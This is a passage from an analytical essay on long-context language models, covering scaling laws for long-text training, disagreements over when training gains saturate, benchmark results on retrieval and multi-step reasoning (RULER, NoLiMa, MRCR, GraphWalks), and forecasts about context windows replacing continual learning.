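where N is the number of parameters, S and T are the numbers of tokens in the short and long stages, and the other seven symbols are fitted constants. When they fitted the law to the three smallest sizes, it predicted the results of the fourth with an average error of 1.43%. Fitted to four sizes, it predicted the fifth, which is more than three times as large as the fourth, with an error of 1.71%. A version that pooled short and long tokens into one total did worse, with errors of 2.53% and 2.40%, so the two kinds of training aren't interchangeable.

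For the largest model with the most training of both kinds in the grid, the fitted constants give these values:

| Input | Amount | Contribution to the loss, in nats | Reduction from doubling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 821 million | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Short-text tokens | 370 billion | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Long-text tokens | 41 billion | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Constant C | | −0.82 | |
| **Total** | | **0.79** | |

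All three inputs matter within this range. An input that made no difference would have counted against the small-model claim or the short-training claim, but there wasn't one. Doubling the long text helps least, but it also adds the fewest tokens. At this point, one more token of long training lowers the loss about four times as much as one more token of short training.

The law also indicates that cutting the model from 821 million parameters to 245 million adds 0.25 nats to the loss, slightly more than the whole contribution of long-text tokens in the table. With the same short-text training, no amount of long-text training would quite let the smaller model catch up with the larger one.

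The terms in this formula add up, so long training lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. The researchers tried several versions in which the inputs interact, and none predicted consistently better. A smooth, additive law is still compatible with the long-context prediction, in which size and long training are useless without each other, because each reduction in loss multiplies the probability of a correct answer. Suppose that an answer has five tokens, that the loss on each is 1.2 nats, and that either more parameters or more long text would lower it by 0.4. The chance of a fully correct answer is then 0.2% with neither improvement, about 2% with one and 14% with both.

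The law can't describe a model with no long training, because its term for long-text tokens grows without limit as their number approaches zero. Every model in the grid had at least 10 long-stage tokens per parameter, so the study measures how much additional long training helps but not how well a model would do with none.

### A hundred billion tokens without a plateau

The researchers then trained the largest model, with 1.22 billion parameters including token embeddings, for much longer, on 99 billion tokens in long sequences. They kept the learning rate constant so they could extend the run as long as they liked, and averaged the last four saved copies at each test to smooth out fluctuations. A law fitted to the four smaller sizes under the same procedure predicted the whole run with an average error of 0.66%, although the run was more than eight times as long as any used in the fit.

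LongPPL was still falling at the end of the run. Part of this could have been general improvement, so the researchers compared LongPPL with the error on tokens that gain nothing from distant text. LongPPL fell proportionally more than three times as fast as that error at the start of the run and more than twice as fast at the end.

Scores on RULER rose too, with no clear sign of a plateau, but only some of its tasks improved. The simplest form of the needle test was at 100% from the start. Scores rose from 19% to 45% for finding the answers to several queries in one text, and from 10% to 29% for finding several values for one query. Scores on the hardest retrieval task and on a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments stayed very low throughout.

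The gains persisted after fine-tuning. After a larger round of fine-tuning, the copy with 8 billion tokens of long-text training averaged 26.5 on four long-text benchmarks, some of which test reasoning, and the copy with 99 billion averaged 30.0. That is a modest gain for twelve times as much text, and each average comes from a single fine-tuning run. Scores also rose with more long-text training in a smaller round of fine-tuning, which was repeated three times.

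### Why the law must fail

The constant C is negative, which can't be right in the long run. As the model and both kinds of training grow, the other three terms shrink towards zero and the predicted loss approaches −0.82. A loss of zero means the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, so a loss of −0.82 would require an average probability of about 2.3.

The researchers treat the law as a description of a finite range. They allowed the constant C to be negative because, when they required it to be zero or more, the fit set it to zero and the error on the largest model rose from 1.71% to 9.05%. Over the sizes they tested, loss falls faster than a power law with a realistic floor would allow. The curve has to flatten at some point, but the data don't show where.

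They calculate that for a model with 10 billion parameters the predicted loss reaches zero at 11 trillion tokens in each stage, or 29.5 trillion with the constants from the second training procedure. They consider these amounts extreme, but larger models reach zero with fewer tokens. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 10 trillion tokens of short training and 1 trillion of long, both sets of constants give a negative loss. Some leading models have long-context stages of about a trillion tokens, so the law breaks down at scales that developers use. The real loss must depart from the law before the prediction reaches zero, since even a very good model can't be certain of every name and number in a government report.

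### What longer windows cost

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* reports that training on longer windows can weaken performance on short texts, but this doesn't show that long training fails to improve long-text ability. Its models made four passes through 2.5 billion tokens of long books, and they got worse once the training window passed about 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, depending on the test. The inputs in those tests averaged 65 tokens for the knowledge questions, 135 for the language-understanding tasks, and 504 for the longest of the prediction tests.

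The best window also depended on the length of the test inputs. In three collections used to test prediction, the best window was 512 tokens for 28-token examples, 2,048 for 88-token examples, and 8,192 for 504-token examples. Across all the tests, the best window was between 15 and 32 times the average input length. This rule is very rough, because it rests on five averages and on windows that double at each step. But it is consistent with ProLong's gain from training on sequences eight times as long as the test inputs, and it suggests that the best training window for long inputs could be very long.

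The study's fine-tuning experiments on Qwen3 models test the effect of the context's relevance, using only short contexts. Each exam question follows eight one-sentence "documents", which typically total about 200 tokens or fewer. In one version, the sentences came from a different subject, and in another, they came from the question's subject and supported the correct answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the smallest and largest models.

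| Sentences supplied in the test | 0.6B, irrelevant in training | 0.6B, relevant in training | 14B, irrelevant in training | 14B, relevant in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 23.2 | 64.7 | 58.4 |
| Supporting the right answer | 47.7 | 73.8 | 86.3 | 89.8 |
| Supporting a wrong answer | 25.6 | 8.9 | 43.0 | 28.5 |

Models trained with helpful sentences came to depend on them and did worse without them. The drop remained when the researchers supplied eight irrelevant sentences instead, so the unfamiliar format wasn't the only cause. In some runs, the researchers updated only part of the network. Models in which they trained only the attention layers were more easily misled than models in which they trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store much of a transformer's factual knowledge.

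The training sentences on the right subject always supported the correct answer, so the models could do well in training without checking them. Including some misleading sentences might have taught the models to check.

Finished models also show a loss on short tasks. The researchers compared long-window and short-window versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the open model Olmo 3, with up to 32 billion parameters, on ordinary short tests. The long-window version was significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. The long-window versions also went through an additional stage of training, so window size is not the only difference. ProLong suggests that developers can avoid most of the damage. In the trials with 40% carefully chosen short text, the average score on short tasks fell only from 66.0 to 65.5, and the score on school mathematics rose slightly.

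### Which results really conflict

The results of *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* are compatible with the scaling law, and a developer could find both in the same model. That paper varied the window at a fixed number of tokens and tested short inputs. The scaling law study varied the number of tokens at a fixed window and tested long inputs.

The studies of how much long-text training is enough are harder to reconcile. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model whose RULER scores had almost stopped rising after 30 billion tokens of long-text training. The developers continued to 117 billion tokens mainly because the component that assigns tokens to experts was still adjusting.

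| Study | Measure | When the gains ended |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Finding one sentence | 0.5 to 5 billion tokens |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | RULER | Within about 1 point of the final score by 30 billion |
| Liang and colleagues | Finding one sentence | Nearly perfect by 20 billion |
| Liang and colleagues | RULER's question-answering tasks | Peak at 100 billion |
| Liang and colleagues | Loss on the words of the hidden sentence | 150 billion |
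| *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* | LongPPL and RULER | Not by 99 billion |

Much of the disagreement comes from the measures. Liang and colleagues found that training looked complete by the needle score while the model was still becoming more confident in the same answers, which they call "deceptive saturation". Over the same period, the model's score on question answering rose from 69 to 79. They conclude that loss on the answer predicts later performance better than the needle score does, but the evidence for that is thin. Across only six saved copies of the model, the average correlation with three benchmarks was 0.82 in absolute value for the loss and 0.75 for the needle score.

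Fu and colleagues are probably right about finding a sentence in a long text, but probably wrong if their claim extends to everything else a model does with one. Liang and colleagues' results give them some support, because most of the heads that retrieve distant text in the Tencent model were in place before training on the 200 billion tokens began.

The Mellum2 and Tsinghua results do conflict, because both used RULER. Diminishing returns may explain part of the conflict. With the constants fitted for the long run, LongPPL falls by about 12% between 4 and 30 billion tokens and another 5% between 30 and 99 billion. One team could reasonably call that continued improvement and another marginal. Mellum2 may also have started with higher scores on the middling retrieval tasks that were still improving in the smaller model. Differences in architecture could also contribute, as the OlmPool experiments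 of Bertsch and colleagues suggest.

### From a billion parameters to the largest models

Liang and colleagues argue that findings from small models lead developers to stop training large ones too early. Their model has 80 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token, and its long-context stage took about 4 × 10²³ operations, more than all of GPT-3's training. But they studied only one size, so they infer the effect of size by comparing their model with other groups' smaller ones, which also differed in data, context window and tests.

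The Tsinghua results cast doubt on a simple version of their argument. A model with 1.22 billion parameters was still improving after 99 billion training tokens, while Tencent's model, with 80 billion parameters, levelled off at around 150 billion tokens. If the need for long text grew in proportion to model size, the Tencent model would have needed several trillion tokens. The comparison is loose, because the Tencent model had already learned to read 32,000 tokens and was only doubling its context window. Still, the results fit the additive law, in which the benefit of long text doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

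Models of about a billion parameters are therefore useful for learning how returns diminish, which tests stop showing progress too soon, and probably which mixtures of text work best. They are a poor basis for predicting how good the largest models will become. The law was accurate for a model three times larger than those in the fit, but that is little evidence that it will hold for one a thousand times larger, and its negative constant means it must fail at some size in between.

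These results are least informative about reasoning. In a model with 1.22 billion parameters, scores on the variable-tracking task stayed near zero even after long-text training was increased at least twelvefold. The small-model claim predicts this, but the researchers don't report whether the model could do the same task in a short text. If it couldn't, the length of the text didn't cause the failure. The small model's scores also don't show how much long text a larger model would need before its score began to rise.

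## How well long-context models find, combine and reason

Researchers can now use test scores to check the full-scale claim that large models built for long inputs and trained on them can reason over them. But tests labeled "long context" measure quite different abilities.

| Task | Example | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | When did the butler lock the cellar? | Locate one sentence and copy from it |
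| **Combining** | Which guests were in the house at nine? | Locate several sentences, in any order, and put them together |
| **Reasoning in steps** | The key changed hands four times. Who had it at midnight? | Find who took the key first, then what that person did with it, and so on |

### Why dependent steps are harder

Within a layer, attention works on all tokens at once. To list the guests at nine o'clock, a model can look up every relevant sentence in the same layer, because no lookup depends on another. Tracking the key is harder, because the model can't look up what the second holder did with it until an earlier layer has identified that holder. A network with 96 layers, like GPT-3, can therefore make at most 96 of these dependent lookups in a row before producing a token. The practical limit is lower, because only a few per cent of attention heads retrieve distant text, and the model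 can make a lookup only in layers that contain them.

In principle, networks can follow a chain in fewer layers than it has steps. One layer links each sentence about the key to the handover before it. The next links it to whatever that earlier sentence was already linked to, so the links span two handovers, then four, then eight as layers are added. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that transformers can follow a chain of k steps this way with only about log₂ k layers. They did not prove that training will find such a network. The shortcut is also less useful when the sentences are out of order, because a token can't use information from later tokens.

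A model can make more lookups in a row if it writes out the steps. Once it has written "the cook gave the key to the gardener", the gardener is part of the input and every layer can use the name. A model with n layers that writes T tokens before it answers can make up to about n × T lookups in a row. But each step still requires a lookup in the original text, which is why Mistral-7B reasoned much worse when Wu and colleagues switched off its retrieval heads.

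### From 6,000 tokens to a million

Early long-context models had trouble even finding information in their input. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and up to 30 short documents (about 6,000 tokens in all), one of which contained the answer. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 76% of questions correctly when the right document came first and 54% when it was in the middle, compared with 56% when it was given no documents. Among Llama 2 models, the 7-billion-parameter version did well only when the right document was near the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions also did well when it was near the beginning.

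Google's Gemini 1.5 seemed to have solved the problem less than a year later. In *Gemini 1.5* (2024), the Gemini Team reported that the Pro model found over 99% of hidden sentences in texts of up to 10 million tokens. *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, a commentary on these models, adds that cost and speed would limit how much of a context window this long people use in practice.

The Gemini Team also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in New Guinea and almost no presence on the web. They put a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences into the prompt. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

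Learning to translate a language from a grammar book in the prompt looks like reasoning over the whole book, since a learner has to apply the grammar's rules one after another. Aycock and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* They separated the book's example sentences from its explanations and found that nearly all the benefit came from the examples. The models they tested, including a smaller Gemini, were mostly finding similar sentences and combining their parts. That is impressive with a book-length prompt, but it is closer to collecting items scattered through a text than to tracking something that changes over the course of it.

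*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) added harder tasks to the simple needle test, such as collecting several values, counting frequent words and following a chain of variable assignments. All 17 models tested had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed satisfactorily at that length. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 96.7 at 4,000 tokens to 94.4 at 128,000, while GPT-4's fell from 96.6 to 81.2.

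### Clues that look nothing like the question

In most needle tests, the question and the hidden sentence share words, so an attention head can match them directly. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes this overlap. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, a model has to use the fact that the museum is in Helsinki.

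"NoLiMa: Long-Context Evaluation Beyond Literal Matching" tested 13 models with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. The models did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 scored less than half of their short-text scores, and GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Having the models write out their reasoning helped but didn't close the gap. On the hardest questions, even OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored below 50% at 32,000 tokens, despite near-perfect scores on short texts.

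Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge, so a low score can reflect missing knowledge as well as poor matching. Missing knowledge can't explain why scores fall as the text gets longer, though, because the same models answered the same questions when the text was short.

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, on tasks that stayed equally hard as the input grew. The main experiment used two kinds of filler text, essays and scientific papers, with one question for each. One of them asked for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate. For each question, the researchers wrote eight sentences to hide in the filler, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related to it. They measured this similarity with embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers.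 Scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.83, where 1 is the highest possible score. They tested each combination at 8 input lengths, with the hidden sentence in 11 positions.

All the models got worse as inputs grew, and the decline was faster when the hidden sentence was less similar to the question. The stronger models handled even the least similar sentences well in short inputs, so those sentences weren't too hard in themselves. The position of the sentence made no notable difference, which suggests that by 2025 models had largely overcome their weakness at using information in the middle of the input for this kind of task.

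Chroma found that false leads, such as a sentence about the best advice from a college *professor*, hurt accuracy more. One false lead lowered it, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with input length. Claude models tended to say that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models more often confidently gave a wrong one. Oddly, models did better when the filler sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays.

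Chroma sells database software for retrieval, which picks out relevant passages so that a model has less text to process. It therefore has a commercial interest in finding that models handle long inputs badly, and one of its experiments supports the case for its product. In that experiment, models answered questions about a chat history better from about 300 relevant tokens than from the full 113,000. However, Chroma published its code, and NoLiMa also found that models do worse on long inputs. Chroma extended the Qwen models' context windows from 32,768 tokens to 131,072 with YaRN, the method of slowing position encodings, so some of their decline may come from a lack of training at those lengths.

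### Eight identical requests

Newer tests reach a million tokens. In multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), the model is given a long artificial conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about owls, among many similar requests. The model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one of the identical requests, such as the sixth. The hardest common version has eight identical requests. A model that picked one of the eight replies at random would score a little over 12.5% on average, because the score measures how closely the text matches the right reply, and a wrong reply can resemble it by chance.

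This task requires combining, because the model must locate all eight requests and put them in order, but it doesn't require lookups that depend on earlier ones.

The test was nearly solved for two identical requests and 128,000 tokens in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 95.2%, according to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*. Google DeepMind reported that year that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given eight identical requests, averaged 58.0% on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and scored 16.4% at a million. The score at a million tokens was little better than guessing. The table compares that result with later ones for eight requests. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), those for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 from the vendor blog CodingFleet, and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic gave the Sonnet 4.5 score when it launched Opus 4.6.

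| Model | Year | Input length, in tokens | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 1 million | 16.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 1 million | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 1 million | 24.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 1 million | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 1 million | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8 |
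| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, suggested that OpenAI may have overcome a persistent weakness of long contexts.

Scores from different companies are only roughly comparable. OpenAI averages over a range of context lengths, which is easier than testing at a full million tokens, and its version of the test isn't necessarily the same as Google's. But the gains within each company are far too large for these differences to explain.

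A high score also doesn't show how a model will perform on inputs longer than those tested. *Long Context Benchmarks* describes how its author had thought GPT-5.2 was unbeatable because it scored 98.2% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and its curve of score against input length looked almost perfect. But the curve stopped at 256,000 tokens, the limit of the model's context window. The decline appeared only when GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million tokens.

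Wizwand's *Long Context on MRCR* compared open-weight and proprietary models in January 2026. Among the open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 55.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking 44.2, compared with 55.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 89.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. The inputs must have been much shorter or contained fewer requests than those in the hardest version of MRCR, where Gemini 3 Pro scored only 24.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the leading open model, thus matched a recent Claude model but was far behind Gemini. It used sparse attention, which reads only selected positions, while Kimi K2 used full attention in every layer, so sparse attention evidently did not rule out a competitive score.

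### Searching a graph

GraphWalks, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, comes closest to isolating dependent steps. It fills the input with a list of links between nodes, each named by a random string of characters, and sets two tasks. In the parents task, the model lists every node that links to a given one, which takes a single round of lookups. In the breadth-first search (BFS) task, the model starts at one node and lists all the nodes a certain number of links away, and it can't begin the second round of lookups until it has the results of the first.

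The score is F1, which combines the share of listed nodes that are right (P) with the share of right nodes that the model listed (R):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Anthropic published results for both tasks at two lengths when it released Claude Mythos 5 in 2026.

| Model | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million | BFS, 256,000 tokens | BFS, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
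| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

Every model did worse when the steps depended on one another. At 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 made almost no mistakes on the parents task but lost nine points on BFS. At a million tokens, GPT-5.5 failed even at much of the single-round task.

Failed lookups can't account for all of Mythos 5's errors on BFS. If a search were only a series of lookups, each as accurate as the model is on the parents task, it would take about 230 lookups for errors to lower the score to 91.1 at 256,000 tokens, but only 9 to lower it to 79.4 at a million. The calculation is rough because F1 isn't a probability, but a search shouldn't get 25 times shorter in a larger graph. The model also seems to make mistakes when carrying intermediate results forward.

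Length may be only part of what makes the million-token version harder. Chroma notes that a longer GraphWalks input also contains a larger graph, which makes the problem itself harder.

Scores have since risen again. Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October as Google's strongest model. Google DeepMind compares it with other models on BFS over inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens.

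| Model | BFS, 256,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 84.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0 |

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* reported that GPT-4.1 scored 19.0 on BFS with inputs over 128,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.8, nearly four times as high, on inputs that were generally longer. That is still well below the 96.3 it scored on MRCR at similar lengths, as one would expect if dependent steps are the remaining difficulty.

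The Claude scores in Google's table are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at the short end of Google's range and 79.4 at the long end, and its successor, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, is unlikely to have dropped to 65. Anthropic had changed the test in two ways. When no nodes qualify, the published scoring gives a correct empty answer zero, while Anthropic gives it full marks. Anthropic also reworded the question to ask for nodes *exactly* N links away, where the original could mean *up to* N. If 3 nodes are one link away and 9 are two links away, a model that reads the original wording as "up to two" and correctly lists all 12 scores only 0.86.

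Google doesn't give its scoring method. If it used the published one, empty answers can explain only a few points, because Gemini 4 Carbon could not have scored 96.2 if more than 3.8% of the problems had empty answers. The wording could matter more. Anthropic also says that the longest problems exceed the limit of its public interface, so an outside tester couldn't have run them on Claude in the normal way. The ranking of companies is therefore doubtful, but the 12-point gain from Argon to Carbon is more trustworthy because both scores come from one company's table.

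Gemini 4 Carbon's result is also relevant to *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, which found that written reasoning stopped helping on long inputs and attributed this to standard attention. Either training can overcome that weakness or Carbon doesn't use standard attention throughout, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Medical records and whole programs

Models might do well on artificial tests built from random links or repeated requests and still be unable to handle long documents from ordinary work. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests whether models can combine information from many documents in long, fragmented medical records like those insurers review. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both with 41.7%. These rates are far below the best scores on MRCR and GraphWalks.

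Such a test can't isolate length, because a model may fail by misjudging a diagnosis that it has read perfectly well.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. The long-context section of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 drops GraphWalks and reports a single test, ProgramBench. The model gets an executable program and its documentation, and must write source code that behaves the same way. It can't use the internet or tools that recover the original code. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, against 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic argues that this measures long-context ability because a run can fill the whole million-token window and the work resembles real use. But much of that window holds the model's own notes and earlier attempts, and some runs are far shorter. A score averaged over all runs doesn't show how performance changes with length, which is the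 subject of the full-scale claim.

Anthropic has since replaced one of the models above with Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI has replaced another with GPT-6.2 Astra (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

### What caused the gains

According to the long-context prediction, such gains come from scale and from training on long inputs. But between 2025 and 2026, companies may have simultaneously changed model size, the amount of long text in training, the architecture, the reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions, and the length of written reasoning. They disclose very little of this. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic's system card for the successor to Mythos 5 mentions web pages, private data and text from other models, followed by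 "rigorous post-training". OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together for GPT-6 Astra.

On the parents task, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same at 256,000 tokens (99.3 and 99.96), but Mythos 5 led by 14 points at a million tokens. A better general grasp of graphs would probably not produce that pattern, so Mythos 5 seems to have gained something specific to length. This argument is weaker than it looks, because differences are hard to see in scores near 100. Opus 4.8 was already losing about 17 times as many points as Mythos 5 at 256,000 tokens.

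The best public evidence on how model size affects long-context performance comes from the three versions of GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't state their sizes, but their names and prices imply which are larger.

| BFS score | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs under 128,000 tokens | 25.0 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Inputs over 128,000 tokens | 2.9 | 15.0 | 19.0 |

The mini version matched the full model on shorter inputs but fell behind on longer ones, where the smallest version failed almost completely. The small-model claim predicts something like this. Still, all three declined steeply, and OpenAI may have trained them differently.

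Claude's MRCR scores show that newer models don't automatically get better at long inputs. If CodingFleet's figure is right, Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as Opus 4.6 on the same test at the same length. A change in training, or in how the model was set up for the test, is a more plausible cause than a smaller model, since Anthropic is unlikely to have made the model much smaller while improving it elsewhere. A company's most powerful models don't always lead either. In Google's table, Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead of Fable 5.1, which belongs to the line Anthropic designs for the hardest problems. On medical records, Sonnet 5.5 comes within about two points of Fable 5.2.

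MiniMax released its open-weight model M1 in two versions that provide some evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning on its own. One was trained to reason for up to 40,000 tokens, and the other continued the same training to 80,000. On MRCR with two identical requests, the first scored 76.1% and the second 73.4%, according to LLM Stats. The extra training in long reasoning didn't improve retrieval here, although it could still have helped on a task with dependent steps.

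The software around a model also affects its scores. According to Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with the standard testing software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI also lets Astra keep notes and search earlier context windows when it writes code. A user might think the model had read a very long history when it had only looked up a few passages. OpenAI's published scores for Astra are its best across all levels of reasoning effort, so they don't show how well it does when it writes little. OpenAI says that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor, which might mean that it does more of the reasoning inside its layers.

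Some of the gain may have no single cause. Suppose a question takes ten dependent lookups, and a model can manage only three without writing out its reasoning. If it writes out its reasoning and each lookup succeeds 80% of the time, it answers 11% of such questions. If each lookup succeeds 98% of the time but it doesn't write out its reasoning, it answers none. With both improvements, it answers 82%. Most of that gain depends on having both, so there is no fixed way to divide the credit between them.

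Companies could settle much of this without training anything new, because they keep copies of their models saved before the long-context stage and before reinforcement learning. They could run each copy on GraphWalks at 8,000 and 500,000 tokens, with and without written reasoning, and do the same for a smaller model in the same family. The short-training claim would be wrong if the large model already searched the longer graphs well before the long-context stage, and the small-model claim would be wrong if the smaller model caught up once it wrote out its steps.

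## Forecasts that rest on longer contexts

Unlike people, a language model normally doesn't get better at a job by doing it, because its parameters stay fixed after release. It can learn an office's habits or a program's layout from the text in its context window, but it doesn't keep what it learned for the next conversation. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Some forecasters think models could do without it if their context windows were long enough to hold months or years of experience. Their forecast depends on the full-scale claim, because a model would have to reason over all that text, not just find things in it.

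### Three years of experience in one window

Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about AI hardware and forecasting, made this case in 2025. Suppose that a person reads or thinks about 40,000 tokens a day. A month of experience is then 1.2 million tokens, and three years come to

$$40{,}000 \times 365 \times 3 \approx 44 \text{ million tokens}$$

Three years of experience would need a window 44 times as long as the million-token windows that several companies already offered. Nesov thought that more scale and reinforcement learning that rewards good use of very long contexts might together be enough, but was not certain. Even if this worked, a company would have no simple way to combine what many copies of a model had learned separately.

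Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, did a similar calculation with a higher daily rate. Someone who reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks in words for six hours at the speed of speech processes about 90,000 tokens, which Epoch rounds up to 100,000. At that rate, 44 million tokens last a little over 14 months. Images fill the context window much faster. If a model sees two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each, a million tokens cover 33 minutes of computer work, and 10 billion cover about eight months of continuous recording.

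### Room for 44 million tokens

Nesov's argument that such windows would become feasible was mainly about memory. A very long text needs a large KV cache, and Nvidia's newer systems link many chips so that they can share a much larger cache. The table gives Nesov's figures for each system's fast memory. Its last two columns show how many tokens would fit at GPT-3's 4.7 megabytes per token and at DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes, ignoring the space that the parameters need.

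| System | Expected in use | Memory, in terabytes | Tokens, GPT-3's cache | Tokens, DeepSeek's cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with 8 chips | Early 2025 | 0.64 to 1.44 | Up to 0.3 million | Up to 1.6 billion |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2025 | 14 | 3 million | 16 billion |
| GB300 NVL72 | 2026 | 20 | 4 million | 22 billion |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2028 | 147 | 31 million | 165 billion |

Memory chips no longer improve exponentially, so sceptics reply that windows needn't keep growing as they have since 2019. Memory per chip was at most 0.18 terabytes in the older servers and is 0.19 in the GB200 system and 0.28 in the GB300. Nearly all of the gain in Nesov's table comes from linking more chips, which costs money. But the sceptics overlook how much smaller the cache has become. A cache for 44 million tokens would take up 208 terabytes with GPT-3's design, which is more than even the 2028 system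 has, but only 39 gigabytes with DeepSeek's.

Training is therefore now a more obvious obstacle than memory. Developers would still need to train a model to use 44 million tokens, and documents of even half a million tokens are scarce.

### Windows stopped growing

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. It collected the window sizes and release dates of 123 models, kept those whose windows were among the ten longest when they came out, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window size. The 90% confidence interval runs from 10-fold to 50-fold a year.

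The method probably makes growth look faster than it was. The first ten models in the data automatically count among the ten longest, so Llama 2 qualifies with 4,000 tokens even though Claude 2 had launched a week earlier with 100,000. These low early points make the line steeper. The record context length alone rose from Claude 2's 100,000 tokens in July 2023 to 10 million for Meta's Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, or about 14-fold a year.

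The growth of context windows then stalled. LLM Gateway, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists several models from 2026, but the longest window on its list is 2 million tokens and most of the leading models have about a million. If windows had grown 30-fold a year from a million tokens in June 2025, they would have passed 44 million in the summer of 2026 and 160 million by December. Even at 10-fold a year, they would now be above 30 million. In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Kai Williams had given an 80% chance that frontier windows would stay around a million tokens.

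Epoch had named two bottlenecks, cost and the pace of research. Google DeepMind decided against releasing a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive to run. According to Willison, OpenAI still charged extra in March 2026 for prompts above 272,000 tokens and Google for those above 200,000, although Anthropic had just dropped its surcharge. Research slows because if a model works for weeks before anyone can tell whether a new training method helped, researchers can test fewer ideas. They can run experiments in parallel, but they often need the result of one to choose the next.

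The size of a model's window is also a poor guide to how much of it the model can use. Epoch estimated the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80% on two tests, MRCR and one about stories. For the top models, this length had risen more than 250-fold in nine months. Llama 4 Scout has a window of 10 million tokens, but its estimated length was only 464 tokens.

The 250-fold figure is shaky. Epoch used the easiest form of MRCR, with two identical requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 877,000 tokens by this measure, but with eight identical requests it stayed above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. Two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same version date, 25 March 2025, differ ninefold, at about 123,000 and 14,000 tokens. Epoch's annual growth rate for usable length has a confidence interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold, and Epoch says the rate is hard to estimate precisely.

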